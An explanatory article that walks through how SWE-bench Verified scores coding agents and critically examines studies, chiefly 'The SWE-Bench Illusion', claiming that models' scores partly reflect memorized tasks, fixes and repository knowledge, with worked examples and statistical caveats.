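# "The SWE-Bench Illusion": memorization behind coding-agent benchmark scores

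## How SWE-bench scores a coding agent, and how memory could raise the score

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks, that measures how well AI systems repair real software. From 2024 on, companies that build large language models routinely quoted scores on one part of it, SWE-bench Verified, when they released a new model. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (June 2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, researchers at Purdue University and Microsoft, argued that those scores partly reflect memory, because the tasks come from public code that was very likely in the models' training data. The best model in their study, OpenAI's o3, could name a file that needed repair in 76% of the Verified tasks when given only the project's name and the bug report. Whether that matters depends on what a coding agent normally sees during a task and how its work is scored.

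### From a bug report to a task

Open-source projects do much of their work publicly on sites such as GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature posts an *issue*. A developer responds with a *patch*, a set of changes to the code files, and submits it as a *pull request*. Other developers discuss the pull request, and the project's maintainers may merge it into the official code. Careful contributors also include tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result, to help catch the bug if it returns.

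In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this routine into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each candidate, they ran the new tests once without the developers' fix and once with it. They kept only the candidates that installed and ran, and in which at least one test switched from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

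The system being tested is now usually an agent, a language model with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. It receives the text of the issue and the project's complete code as it stood just before the fix. The issue averages 195 words, and the code averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The developers' own fix (the *gold patch*) changes about 33 lines in one or two files, so much of the agent's job is finding the right place to edit. The agent doesn't see the gold patch or the tests that decide whether it succeeded.

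The hidden tests come in two groups. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is applied, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken existing behavior. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task also has 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent must pass all of a task's tests to get any credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated function scores the same as an empty patch. The scoring doesn't compare the agent's patch with the gold patch, so a different fix gets full credit if it passes the tests. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every test.

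The first pass rates, in 2023, were very low. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best with 1.96%, working from files that a keyword search had picked.

### The Verified subset

Flawed tasks caused some of the early failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether that is intended. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code emits a deprecation warning with one exact wording. The developers settled on that warning in a discussion the agent cannot read, so an agent could understand the problem perfectly and still fail.

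OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and with other defects included, 68.3% were discarded. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer over an hour, then added others at random to bring the set to 500.

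GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 33.2% of the tasks in this subset, compared with 16% on the full benchmark. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. But the pass rate also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as you would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

SWE-bench Verified caught on quickly. Its score became a standard figure in announcements of frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which also explains why the company stopped reporting it. When Liang and colleagues wrote, the score to beat was "over 70%", or more than 350 of the 500 tasks, which they cite for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus with tools and one attempt per task. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a two-point lead over a competitor amounts to ten more bugs fixed.

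Such figures need careful reading even if memory plays no part. They measure a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Developers also did not always run the whole set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 477 for GPT-5. Most of the tasks are also small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%.

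### One task from start to finish

A typical small task, `scikit-learn__scikit-learn-10297`, concerns `RidgeClassifierCV`, a scikit-learn component that learns to sort data points into categories. Its alpha setting controls how strongly it favors simple solutions. The component picks the best alpha by cross-validation, which means it tries several values and checks each on data left out of the fitting. Some users want to keep the results of those trials, and the documentation mentioned an option for this, `store_cv_values`.

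In the shortened issue that Liang and colleagues print, a user creates a `RidgeClassifierCV` with `store_cv_values=True` and gets an error about an unexpected argument. The user adds that the argument is not valid, although some of the component's attributes depend on it. An older scikit-learn manual page, *sklearn.linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV*, also omits it from the list of accepted arguments.

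An agent first has to find the faulty code, which is in `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`. `RidgeClassifierCV` builds on a more general class, `_BaseRidgeCV`, which can already store the values. But the classifier has its own constructor (the function that runs when somebody creates the object), which neither accepted the option nor passed it on. The repaired version is public in Debian's *ridge.py*, a copy in the Linux distribution's source archive. Apart from documentation, the only change is that the constructor now takes `store_cv_values`, which is off by default, and passes it to the general class.

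The matching test is in Debian's *test_ridge.py*. It creates the classifier with the option switched on, fits it to five data points with three candidate alphas, and checks that the stored results form a 5 × 1 × 3 array. It then repeats this with three target columns and checks for a 5 × 3 × 3 array. On the old code, the test crashes at the first step with the error from the issue. On the repaired code it passes, because the general class already produces arrays of that shape. The file also tests other behavior, for instance that giving one category a small weight moves a prediction to the other category, and tests like these have to keep passing.

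Memory could help an agent at three points along this path.

A model that remembers the repository could know which file to open. That helps little here, because a search for the class name leads straight to `ridge.py`. Even without the code, a programmer might guess the path, because the user's example imports `linear_model` and the class name begins with "Ridge". Knowing the file helps more when an issue describes a symptom that appears far from its cause. Memory can also mislead a model. By version 0.23 of scikit-learn, the file in Debian's package was named `_ridge.py`, so a model that remembers the newer code accurately could name a path that does not exist in the version it has to repair.

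The model could also have memorized the fix. A model trained on any later copy of `ridge.py` has processed the corrected constructor and may be able to reproduce it without working out what was wrong. This would again save little work here, because a competent programmer can diagnose this bug in a few minutes. For a bug that takes hours to understand, recall could replace the hardest part of the work.

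Finally, an agent could remember details that the hidden tests require but the issue omits. Task 10297 requires no such details, but other tasks in the Verified set do, despite the review. OpenAI gives the example of `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start. In `django__django-14725`, the tests need a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. An agent that doesn't remember the real fix would have to guess these names correctly to pass.

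These three kinds of help affect a score quite differently. Remembering a file or a simple fix changes the pass rate only if the agent would otherwise have failed, and a strong agent will often succeed without help. But remembering an unguessable name turns a near-certain failure into a success. Evidence of memory is therefore not enough to show that a score is inflated, and the size of any inflation has to be measured separately.

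### Contamination and memorization

*Contamination* means a benchmark's tasks or their answers are in a model's training data. *Memorization* means the model can recall specific training content instead of working it out. Contamination does not guarantee memorization, because a model may train on a fix and retain nothing usable from it. Exposure can also help without word-for-word recall. OpenAI compares it to seeing the questions and answers before an exam, where students who saw them will do better than their classmates even if they haven't memorized them.

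Contamination is very hard to avoid for SWE-bench. Every gold patch is a change that the maintainers merged, so every later copy of the project contains the answer. The fix for task 10297 and its test are in scikit-learn's own code and in Debian's archive, and scikit-learn's *Release History* describes the bug and credits the repair to Mabel Villalba-Jiménez. None of these pages contains the name SWE-bench, so even a company that carefully removed the benchmark's files from its training data would still leave them in. Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in the Verified set date from 2020 or earlier, so their fixes have had years to spread. Liang and colleagues note that GitHub code was a prominent part of the training data for earlier models such as LLaMA, PaLM and Codex. On the day it released the Verified set, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text were likely to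 be contaminated.

Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2023. They trained their own model on issues from 37 other projects to keep the benchmark's 12 out of its training set. They also compared scores on fixes from before 2023 with scores on later ones, which the models were less likely to have seen. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer. GPT-4 solved 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer, but it was tested on only a quarter of the tasks. They found the result largely promising, but it is weak evidence that memory doesn't help later models. Scores this low left little room for an advantage to show. The models in this comparison were also given the files to be edited, so remembering where the bug was could not have helped them.

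Liang and colleagues distinguish two forms of memorization. *Instance-specific memorization* is recall of a particular task or its fix, such as the fact that `RidgeClassifierCV` once lacked `store_cv_values` and how the developers fixed it. *Repository-bias memorization* is greater familiarity with the benchmark's projects than with other projects. For example, a model might know that scikit-learn keeps its ridge code in `linear_model` and that the cross-validated variants share a general class. This would help with any bug in that part of the library, including bugs not yet reported. In principle, testing a model on other issues could distinguish the two forms. On new issues from the same 12 projects, a model loses the benefit of instance-specific memorization but keeps its familiarity with the code, while on issues from unrelated projects it loses both.

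"Bias" may be a harsh word for familiarity with a project, because familiarity is useful. A developer with ten years on Django, a framework for building websites, finds bugs in it faster than a newcomer, and nobody considers this cheating. People who use AI to write programs with scikit-learn want the model to know scikit-learn. But familiarity becomes a problem when the score is taken as a measure of general coding ability. Django alone supplies nearly half of the Verified tasks, and five projects supply over 80%. Brand and Denain observe that most software engineers work on private code that no model has trained on. If familiarity accounts for part of the score, a model that solves 70% of the benchmark would solve less than 70% of equally difficult bugs in a company's own codebase. More than a year later, in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) were still trying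 to separate engineering ability from familiarity by disguising the projects' names and layout.

Instance-specific memorization cannot be defended in the same way. It does not help with practical work even on Django or scikit-learn, because the developers fixed the memorized bugs years ago.

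## Naming the file to fix from the issue text alone

The 76% figure for o3 comes from the file-path test, which covers the first part of an agent's job, finding where to edit. Liang and colleagues give the model only the project's name, for example `scikit-learn/scikit-learn`, and the text of the issue. The model cannot search the code or see a list of its files, as an agent normally could. It has to explain its thinking and then give the path of one file that needs to change.

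An answer is correct if it exactly matches the path of any file in the gold patch, so when the patch changes several files, naming one of them is enough. A model gets no credit for an incomplete path, such as `linear_model/ridge.py` instead of `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`, or for naming a different file where a developer could also have fixed the bug.

Liang and colleagues reason that finding the file should require understanding both the issue and the structure of the code, so a model that succeeds without seeing the code may be remembering the answer. But models also learn about code in general, and nobody knows what a model with no memory of these tasks would score. So they ran the same test on several sets of tasks and compared the scores.

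### Six sets of tasks

"The SWE-Bench Illusion" tested ten models, six from OpenAI (two 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3) and four from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4).

"The SWE-Bench Illusion" used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as its main set. For comparison, it included 200 random tasks from the rest of SWE-bench. It also included 217 recent issues from the benchmark's own projects, mostly written after the benchmark was built (the *fresh same-repository tasks*), and 245 tasks in the same style from seven other popular Python projects: Jupyter Notebook, Celery, aiohttp, SciPy, NumPy, PyTorch and pandas (the *outside-repository tasks*). The last two sets are less similar to the main set. They are 39 tasks from RefactorBench, which tests reorganizing code rather than fixing bugs, and 75 tasks from an internal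 C# benchmark.

The scores below come from the December 2025 version of the paper. The averages are simple means of the ten scores its charts give for each set, and do not appear in the paper.

| Task set | Tasks | Lowest to highest model | Average | Average without path clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
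| Fresh same-repository tasks | 217 | 43–59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Outside-repository tasks | 245 | 46–56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 17–51% | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| C# tasks | 75 | 20–36% | 25.1% | 12.1% |

The last column covers only issues without a file path or an import statement (a line of code that names a module the program uses). On the 365 Verified tasks that remain, the models still scored between 50% and 70%, and o3 again scored highest.

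Liang and colleagues infer both kinds of memorization from these results. Within SWE-bench's own projects, scores are lower on the other SWE-bench tasks than on Verified, and lower still on fresh issues. General familiarity with a project should help with all three, so they attribute the decline to instance-specific memorization. They suggest that models have seen the Verified tasks most because these circulate most widely. Scores on the outside projects are also well below those on Verified, although these projects are popular too and probably well represented in training data. Liang and colleagues attribute this drop to repository-bias memorization.

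RefactorBench and the C# tasks add little to the argument. A RefactorBench instruction averages 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 451 for a Verified issue, and its projects have about 50% more files to choose from. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the short instructions complicate the comparison. In Python, a programmer can often work out a file's path from its module name, because module names follow the names of folders and files. C# has no such rule. The models named the right file for an average of about 19 of the 75 C# issues, and the filtered scores imply that about 11 of those successes came from the 11 issues that contained path information. The paper's conclusion cites drops of "up to 47 percentage points" on external projects as evidence of repository bias, but the largest drop in the charts, o3-mini's fall from 68% on Verified to 21% on C#, involves a change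 of language as well as project.

### Guessing a path from the issue

A model could get many of these answers right without remembering the task, just as a programmer might guess the path for the `RidgeClassifierCV` issue. The filter uses simple text rules that remove only the most obvious clues, so an issue that names a class or function or quotes an error message can pass through and still point to one part of the library. Some issues contain the answer to the whole task. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that Aleithan and colleagues checked successful SWE-bench patches by hand in 2024 and found that for 32.67% of them, the solution was already in the issue or its comments. That figure overstates the problem here because a model in the file-path test doesn't see the later comments. Still, if a user writes "changing this line fixes it" and pastes the line, a model may only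 need to work out which file contains it.

Other researchers treat matching names as an ordinary way to find files. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, describe a tool that asks a model to pick the ten test files most relevant to an issue. They report about 95% accuracy and argue that memorization matters little for this step because it "works based on issue and file-name matching". Their model chooses ten files from a list, which is much easier than the file-path test. They also had a reason to play down contamination, since they were defending their own results. Still, their argument is a reminder that issue texts and file names often share words.

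The 76% accuracy sounds suspicious, but Liang and colleagues don't compare it with how well someone who knows scikit-learn or Django but has never read the particular issue would do. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the 76% is surprising.

Guessing from names does not easily explain why scores differ between sets, though. The names in scikit-learn are as informative for a bug reported in 2024 as for one reported in 2018, so a model that was only guessing from them should do about equally well on old and new issues from the same project. Direct clues are also about equally common across the sets, with path information in 27% of the Verified issues and 26% of both the fresh and outside issues.

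### Old issues and new ones

The drop from Verified to the other SWE-bench tasks is small, 3.5 points on average, and may be chance. Another random draw of 200 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. For two sets with success rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, the typical size of this chance variation in the difference, the *standard error*, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

If a single model names the correct file for 67% of one set of 500 tasks and 63.5% of another set of 200, the gap is 3.5 points. The standard error of that gap is about 4 points, which is larger than the gap.

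Nine of the ten models scored higher on Verified. The exception is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with 62% on Verified and 66% on the others. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the models all answered the same questions. If the 200 tasks happened to include a few more obscure bugs than usual, all ten scores would be lower. Testing ten models reduces the noise from any one model's lucky or unlucky answers, but not the noise from the choice of tasks.

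Even if the gap is real, it could exist because OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear issues, which make the file easier to find. So the test gives little reason to think that models remember the Verified tasks better than the rest of SWE-bench.

Models score an average of 17 points lower on the fresh tasks than on Verified. This is more than four times the standard error of a single model's gap, and all ten models show gaps of between 14 and 22 points. Without path clues, the average gap is slightly larger, at 19.5 points. Clearer issues probably don't explain the gap either, because models still score 13.5 points higher on the other SWE-bench tasks, which did not pass Verified's review, than on the fresh ones.

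Models are better at naming the file to fix for old SWE-bench issues than for new issues in the same projects. Memory of the old issues and their fixes would produce this pattern, but so would some other causes.

Developers keep adding, splitting and renaming a project's files after a model's training ends (scikit-learn's `ridge.py`, for example, became `_ridge.py`). A model that knew a project's 2022 layout perfectly, but had never seen any of its issues, would do worse on a bug in a file created in 2025. That drop would come from outdated knowledge of the project rather than from memory of particular tasks. One way to check would be to keep only the fresh tasks whose files already existed, under the same names, well before each model's training data ended.

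The bugs may also have changed, for instance if the easy ones in a mature library were fixed long ago. The number of files in each fix affects the score too, because a model needs to name only one of them. Liang and colleagues compare project file counts and issue lengths for Verified, RefactorBench and C#, but not for the fresh or outside tasks, where the comparison would be most useful.

The 17-point gap could also understate the effect of memory. The "fresh" issues are mostly newer than the benchmark, which appeared in 2023, but not necessarily newer than the models. Several of the models came out in 2025, so their training data could include some of the fresh issues and their fixes.

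### The repository gap in the first version and the last

The case for repository bias depends on comparing the fresh tasks, which are new issues from SWE-bench's projects, with the outside tasks, which come from other projects. If models know SWE-bench's projects unusually well, they should do better on the fresh tasks. The gap between Verified and the outside tasks cannot isolate the effect of the project, because those two sets also differ in whether the tasks belong to a well-known benchmark.

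In the first version of the paper, a June 2025 preprint, the models averaged 58.9% on the fresh tasks and 46.1% on the outside tasks (again calculated from the charts), a gap of almost 13 points. Liang and colleagues later replaced both samples, and by the August 2025 revision the charts had the scores in the table above. The models now average 50.0% on the fresh tasks and 50.4% on the outside tasks. Four models do better on the fresh tasks, four on the outside tasks, and two score the same on both.

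The new samples therefore widen the gap between Verified and the fresh tasks, which suggests that having seen the old issues helps somewhat, but they remove the gap that suggested repository bias. The filtered scores differ by only 1.6 points, which is also well within chance.

This doesn't prove that repository bias is absent. The standard error of the difference between these two sets is almost 5 points for a single model, so a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed. The description of the outside tasks gives no date limit. If many of them are old, models may remember some of their fixes, which would raise the outside scores and hide an advantage for SWE-bench's projects. NumPy, pandas and PyTorch are also among the best-known Python projects, so equal scores on them don't rule out a drop on private code.

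Some of the text in the paper's December 2025 version no longer matches its charts. The text still gives 50–68% for the fresh tasks, while the chart shows 43–59%. It says that every model scores below 53% on the outside tasks, but Claude Opus 4 scores 56% and o3 scores 55%. It also says that all ten models rank the task sets in the same order, but the models split evenly on whether the fresh or outside tasks rank higher.

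The abstract, which is the part most people read, has the same problem. NeurIPS lists the paper by Liang and colleagues among its 2025 entries. The paper was also on the program of the International Conference on Software Engineering in Rio de Janeiro on 15 April 2026, in the track on software engineering in practice, and its abstract there still contrasts 76% on Verified with "up to 53%" elsewhere. Song repeats this contrast as an established result. The current charts instead show best scores of 76% on Verified and 56% elsewhere. The difference is still large, but those two scores come from different models. For o3 alone, the scores are 76% and 55%.

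### A similar test on other benchmarks

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, using different comparison tasks. They took 500 issues from BeetleBox, a large collection of bug reports, with 100 each from Ansible, Apache Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain. One of the researchers read these issues and replaced the vague ones, which makes the comparison with the reviewed Verified set fairer. They also used tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues: 109 from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025. They say the models' training data ended by November 2024, so neither model should have seen the SWE-rebench tasks.

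"The SWE-Bench Illusion" tested the models with the issue text alone, and again with the issue text and a list of all the paths in the project, but not the contents of the files. The table shows how often the models named at least one correct file, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second.

| Task set | Issues | Issue text only | Issue text and list of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 73%, 71% | 84%, 82% |
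| BeetleBox | 500 | 43%, 45% | 69%, 60% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 35%, 39% | 87%, 82% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 34%, 30% | 74%, 70% |

In the test by Prathifkumar and colleagues, Verified's lead from the issue text alone is 26 to 41 points, larger than in the original test. The basic finding therefore holds with other researchers and other tasks. Part of the difference may come from the setup, because they describe the input as just the issue. If they left out the project's name, the model also had to recognize the project, which is easier for Django than for a less famous library.

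The more dramatic figure in the abstract, that the models were "6 times better at finding edited files" on Verified, comes from a stricter measure that requires the model to name every file in the fix. On that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on Verified and 12% on BeetleBox, a ratio of a little over five. But naming every file is much harder when a fix changes four files than when it changes one, and the benchmarks seem to differ a lot in how many files their fixes change. With the list of files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one correct file for 87% of the January tasks but every file for only 43%, compared with 84% and 76% for Verified. The two measures would be the same if every fix changed a single file, so the January fixes probably change several files much more often. When one correct file is enough, Verified's lead over BeetleBox shrinks from more than five times to about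 1.7 times.

The list of files affects the results more than anything else in the experiment. It adds about 11 points on Verified, but 52 and 43 points on the January tasks, which brings them level with Verified. On the September tasks, it reduces Verified's lead to 10 and 12 points, which could be chance with only 50 tasks. BeetleBox remains 15 to 23 points behind, which suggests that its bugs are harder to locate even for a model that knows which files exist.

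For the January tasks, then, the models were mainly missing knowledge of which files the project contained. They had that knowledge for SWE-bench's projects, whether from the issues and fixes themselves or from the projects' code. A working agent doesn't need to remember file names, because it can list the files with a single command before editing anything.

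## Reproducing the fix from memory

Remembering the fix could help an agent far more than remembering file names. To test whether models remember fixes, Liang and colleagues asked them to rewrite functions that the gold patch had changed, and to continue the code from the point where the fix begins.

### Rewriting a missing function

For the function-reproduction test, Liang and colleagues take a file as it stood before the fix and remove every function that the gold patch changes. The model gets one attempt to reproduce those functions from the issue, the file's path, the functions' names and the rest of the file. It doesn't get the functions' parameters or documentation, or any other file. Liang and colleagues argue that a model can reproduce a function from so little information only if it has seen that function before.

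In the `RidgeClassifierCV` task, a programmer could write most of the missing code without having seen the fix. The missing function is the constructor. The rest of the file still contains the constructor of the more general class, which takes nearly the same options, and the user's example in the issue passes three of those options.

The score is the *5-gram overlap*, the share of five-token sequences in the model's output that also occur in the developers' fixed code. If a sequence g occurs m(g) times in the output and r(g) times in the fixed code, then

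overlap = Σ min( m(g), r(g) ) / Σ m(g),

where both sums run over all the distinct sequences in the output. Taking the smaller count means that a model gets no extra credit for repeating a line that the developers wrote once.

The fix for `django__django-11451`, a task about Django's login code, adds the check `if username is None or password is None: return`. If each word and the colon count as one token, the check has ten tokens and six five-token sequences. A model that ends the line with `return None` produces seven sequences, six of which match, so it scores 86%. A model that swaps `username` and `password` scores 0%, because its version shares no five-token sequence with the original. All three versions do the same thing. The real test compares whole functions, so one swap lowers the score much less, but the score still measures wording rather than correctness.

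Claude Opus 4's overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on fresh tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on tasks from outside projects. Memory of old, widely copied code would produce this order. But the differences between the sets are much smaller for several of the OpenAI models, so the pattern is less uniform than in the file-path test.

Liang and colleagues call this kind of similarity a noisy indicator, because any correct solution shares some text with the real one. In *BenchChecker*, a method for detecting contamination, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) add that similarity can overstate or understate memorization, since a model can work out a fix that resembles the developers' fix, or remember the idea behind a fix but write it differently. Comparing several sets of tasks helps only if their functions are about equally predictable. A set with many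 short, conventional functions would score higher even if no model had seen any of them.

### The fixed code or the buggy code

Most of a function stays the same when a developer fixes a bug in it. A model could therefore score well by remembering the old function, bug included, which would not help an agent that can simply read the old code. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues also measure the overlap with the buggy version and subtract it:

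difference = overlap with the fixed code − overlap with the buggy code.

Lines found in both versions count equally towards both overlaps, so they cancel out. A positive difference means the output is closer to the fix.

On Verified, Claude Opus 4 has the largest difference, 6.2 points. Its overlap with the buggy code must then be about 29%, so most of the text it reproduced was not specific to the fix. Of the eight models in this comparison, which leaves out o3 and o4-mini, six lean towards the fixed code by 2.2 to 6.2 points, while GPT-4.1 and o3-mini stay within a point of zero. (The paper's text gives a range of "+2 to -6", but the minus sign looks like a misprint, since the chart puts Claude Opus 4 at 6.2.)

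On the fresh tasks, the models' code is about as close to the buggy code as to the fix, or closer. Both versions of GPT-4o are more than 3 points closer to the buggy code. You would expect this if a model trained on the project before the developers fixed the bug. So a negative difference can also be a sign of memory, but of the project's older code, which doesn't raise the pass rate.

A positive difference is harder to interpret because the model is given the issue. If the issue clearly explains what is wrong, a model that was never trained on the fix will still tend to write the corrected behavior. The two versions of GPT-4o lean towards the fix by more than 2 points on Verified, but all four OpenAI models in the comparison are within 0.2 points of zero on the other SWE-bench tasks, whose fixes are just as public. Either the Verified fixes appeared more often in the models' training data,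 or Verified's clearer issues made the answer easier to work out.

The C# tasks make the results even harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues report a strong lean towards the fixed code there too, which they take as a sign that models may have memorized that benchmark. But in the file-path test, they used low scores on the same tasks as evidence of how models perform on unfamiliar projects. Models might remember these projects' code without remembering their file names, but then the C# tasks are not a clean comparison for either test.

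### Continuing the code before a fix

In the prefix-completion test, the prompt doesn't describe the bug, so the model cannot infer the fix from the issue. For each place that the gold patch changes, Liang and colleagues give the model the lines just before it and ask it to continue. They compare the continuation with the developers' code, line by line, for as many lines as the patch changed there.

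The share of Verified tasks with at least one exact match ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.

These figures are difficult to judge because Liang and colleagues ran the test only on Verified. Many fixes are short, and some of the changed lines are easy to predict, such as another import in a list or another option that a constructor passes along in the usual way. A patch that changes five places also gives the model five chances of a match. A match rate of 31.6% would be strong evidence if models matched only 3% of fixes written after their training ended, but it would mean little if they matched 25%. The fresh tasks newer than each model's training data could have supplied this baseline.

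Wu and colleagues show how to design such a test so that predictable code doesn't count. They also give a model the start of a code snippet and check whether it continues correctly, but they only use snippets that occur more than once in the project, since models memorize repeated text more readily. The part to be completed must also be rare in other projects and hard for a separate reference model to predict from the preceding code. Because a single correct completion could still be luck, they estimate how often a model would succeed on a project it had never seen, then calculate the probability of getting at least the observed number of correct completions by chance. If the estimated success rate were 10%, for example, five or more correct completions in 20 attempts would happen about 4% of the time.

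This test shows whether a model trained on the project at all. To decide whether a particular fix was in the training data, Wu and colleagues check whether the project's public code still contained it at the training cutoff. If it did, that is evidence of contamination, but not of memorization.

### Asking models what they remember

OpenAI took a more direct approach in February 2026, when it explained why it had stopped reporting Verified scores. It used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the set. GPT-5 could see the task's ID, the issue, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its instructions and questions or write the opening words of the other model's answer.

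After each turn, a judge model labeled how much new information about the task the answer contained, and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions. OpenAI staff then reviewed the examples they published.

The most striking example is `django__django-11099`. The patterns Django used to check usernames for forbidden characters ended in `$`, which also accepts a line break after the name. GPT-5 sent Gemini 3 Flash the task's ID and a request for the full issue text and the gold patch. Gemini's output named the right file and both classes that needed to change, replaced `$` with `\Z` in each pattern, and gave the correct line numbers.

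The original issue makes this example more convincing. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse suggested starting the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z`. The developer who fixed the bug found that `\A` made no difference and kept the old `^`. Gemini gave the developer's version, so it was not just repeating the issue's suggestion.

Gemini did not reproduce everything word for word, however. The first sentence of its description matches the issue almost exactly, but the rest is a paraphrase, and it wrongly places the final pattern in the issue, where Grosse had written the other one. The corrected line is also in Django's later source code, and the number in the task's ID is the number of the pull request on GitHub. Gemini could have learned all of this from Django's public records rather than SWE-bench's files, but it can reproduce the fix from memory in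 either case.

OpenAI writes that all the models it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the issue for "certain tasks", but it doesn't say how many. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview published with the announcement, the OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins says "many instances", also without a number. What OpenAI published would fit 3 successes in 500 tasks or 300. Chen and colleagues, who disguised the projects' names and layout, later used human judges in a similar procedure and reported that each model recalled the patch or tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

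As a rough comparison, OpenAI ran the same questioning on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks. It found fewer and weaker cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch. This suggests that persistent questioning alone doesn't explain the strong cases on Verified. But longer patches are harder to reproduce in full even for a model that has seen them, so the difference in exposure may be smaller than it looks.

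### Solving the same task five times

A model that can recite a fix when asked may not use it when working on the bug. In March 2026, Song proposed Cross-Context Verification, a way to look for recall while a model is solving the task. It gives the model the same issue in several sessions with no shared history. Song assumes that a model will give the same answer each time if it remembers the fix, but will vary its solution if it works the problem out. Small differences in how the hardware runs the model cause some variation even at *temperature* 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token.

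Song ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of nine Verified tasks. Three were the tasks from OpenAI's published examples, three had known problems with their tests, and three were controls with no sign of either. The contamination score combines g, the average similarity to the gold patch, d, the diversity of the five answers, and s, the spread in their similarity to the gold patch:

score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s).

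Song treats a score of 0.6 or more as a sign of recall. The last column below comes from separate runs in which Song applied the patches to the project and ran the tests.

| Task | Chosen as | Different solutions in 5 sessions | Similarity to gold patch | Score | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 | Suspected recall | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5 of 5 |
| django-11099 | Suspected recall | 1 | 0.911 | 0.956 | 5 of 5 |
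| astropy-13236 | Suspected recall | 5 | 0.297 | 0.509 | 0 of 5 |
| astropy-7606 | Faulty tests | 1 | 0.283 | 0.641 | 0 of 5 |
| django-10097 | Faulty tests | 4 | 0.354 | 0.429 | 0 of 5 |
| matplotlib-20488 | Faulty tests | 5 | 0.093 | 0.368 | 0 of 5 |
| pytest-7571 | Control | 5 | 0.414 | 0.529 | 0 of 5 |
| xarray-3151 | Control | 5 | 0.394 | 0.457 | 0 of 5 |
| scikit-learn-14894 | Control | 4 | 0.211 | 0.406 | 0 of 5 |

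Song reports "perfect separation" between contaminated and genuine answers, with a probability of about 0.012 that it arose by chance. But Song had already moved astropy-7606 into the contaminated group and astropy-13236 out of it after seeing how the model behaved, and groups sorted this way will naturally separate well. With the original labels, the same calculation gives about 0.048, and one of the three tasks suspected of contamination scores below a control.

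A more serious problem is that the issues in the two clearest cases contain the answers. In *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* (django-11451), Augustin quotes the function and proposes the two lines that became the fix. Grosse's issue for django-11099 includes a complete corrected pattern that works as well as the final one. Claude had both texts in its prompt, so five identical answers could mean that it copied the suggestion five times. Its patches did fit project files it had not seen, which suggests that it remembered the surrounding code, but this familiarity with Django doesn't show that it remembered the fix.

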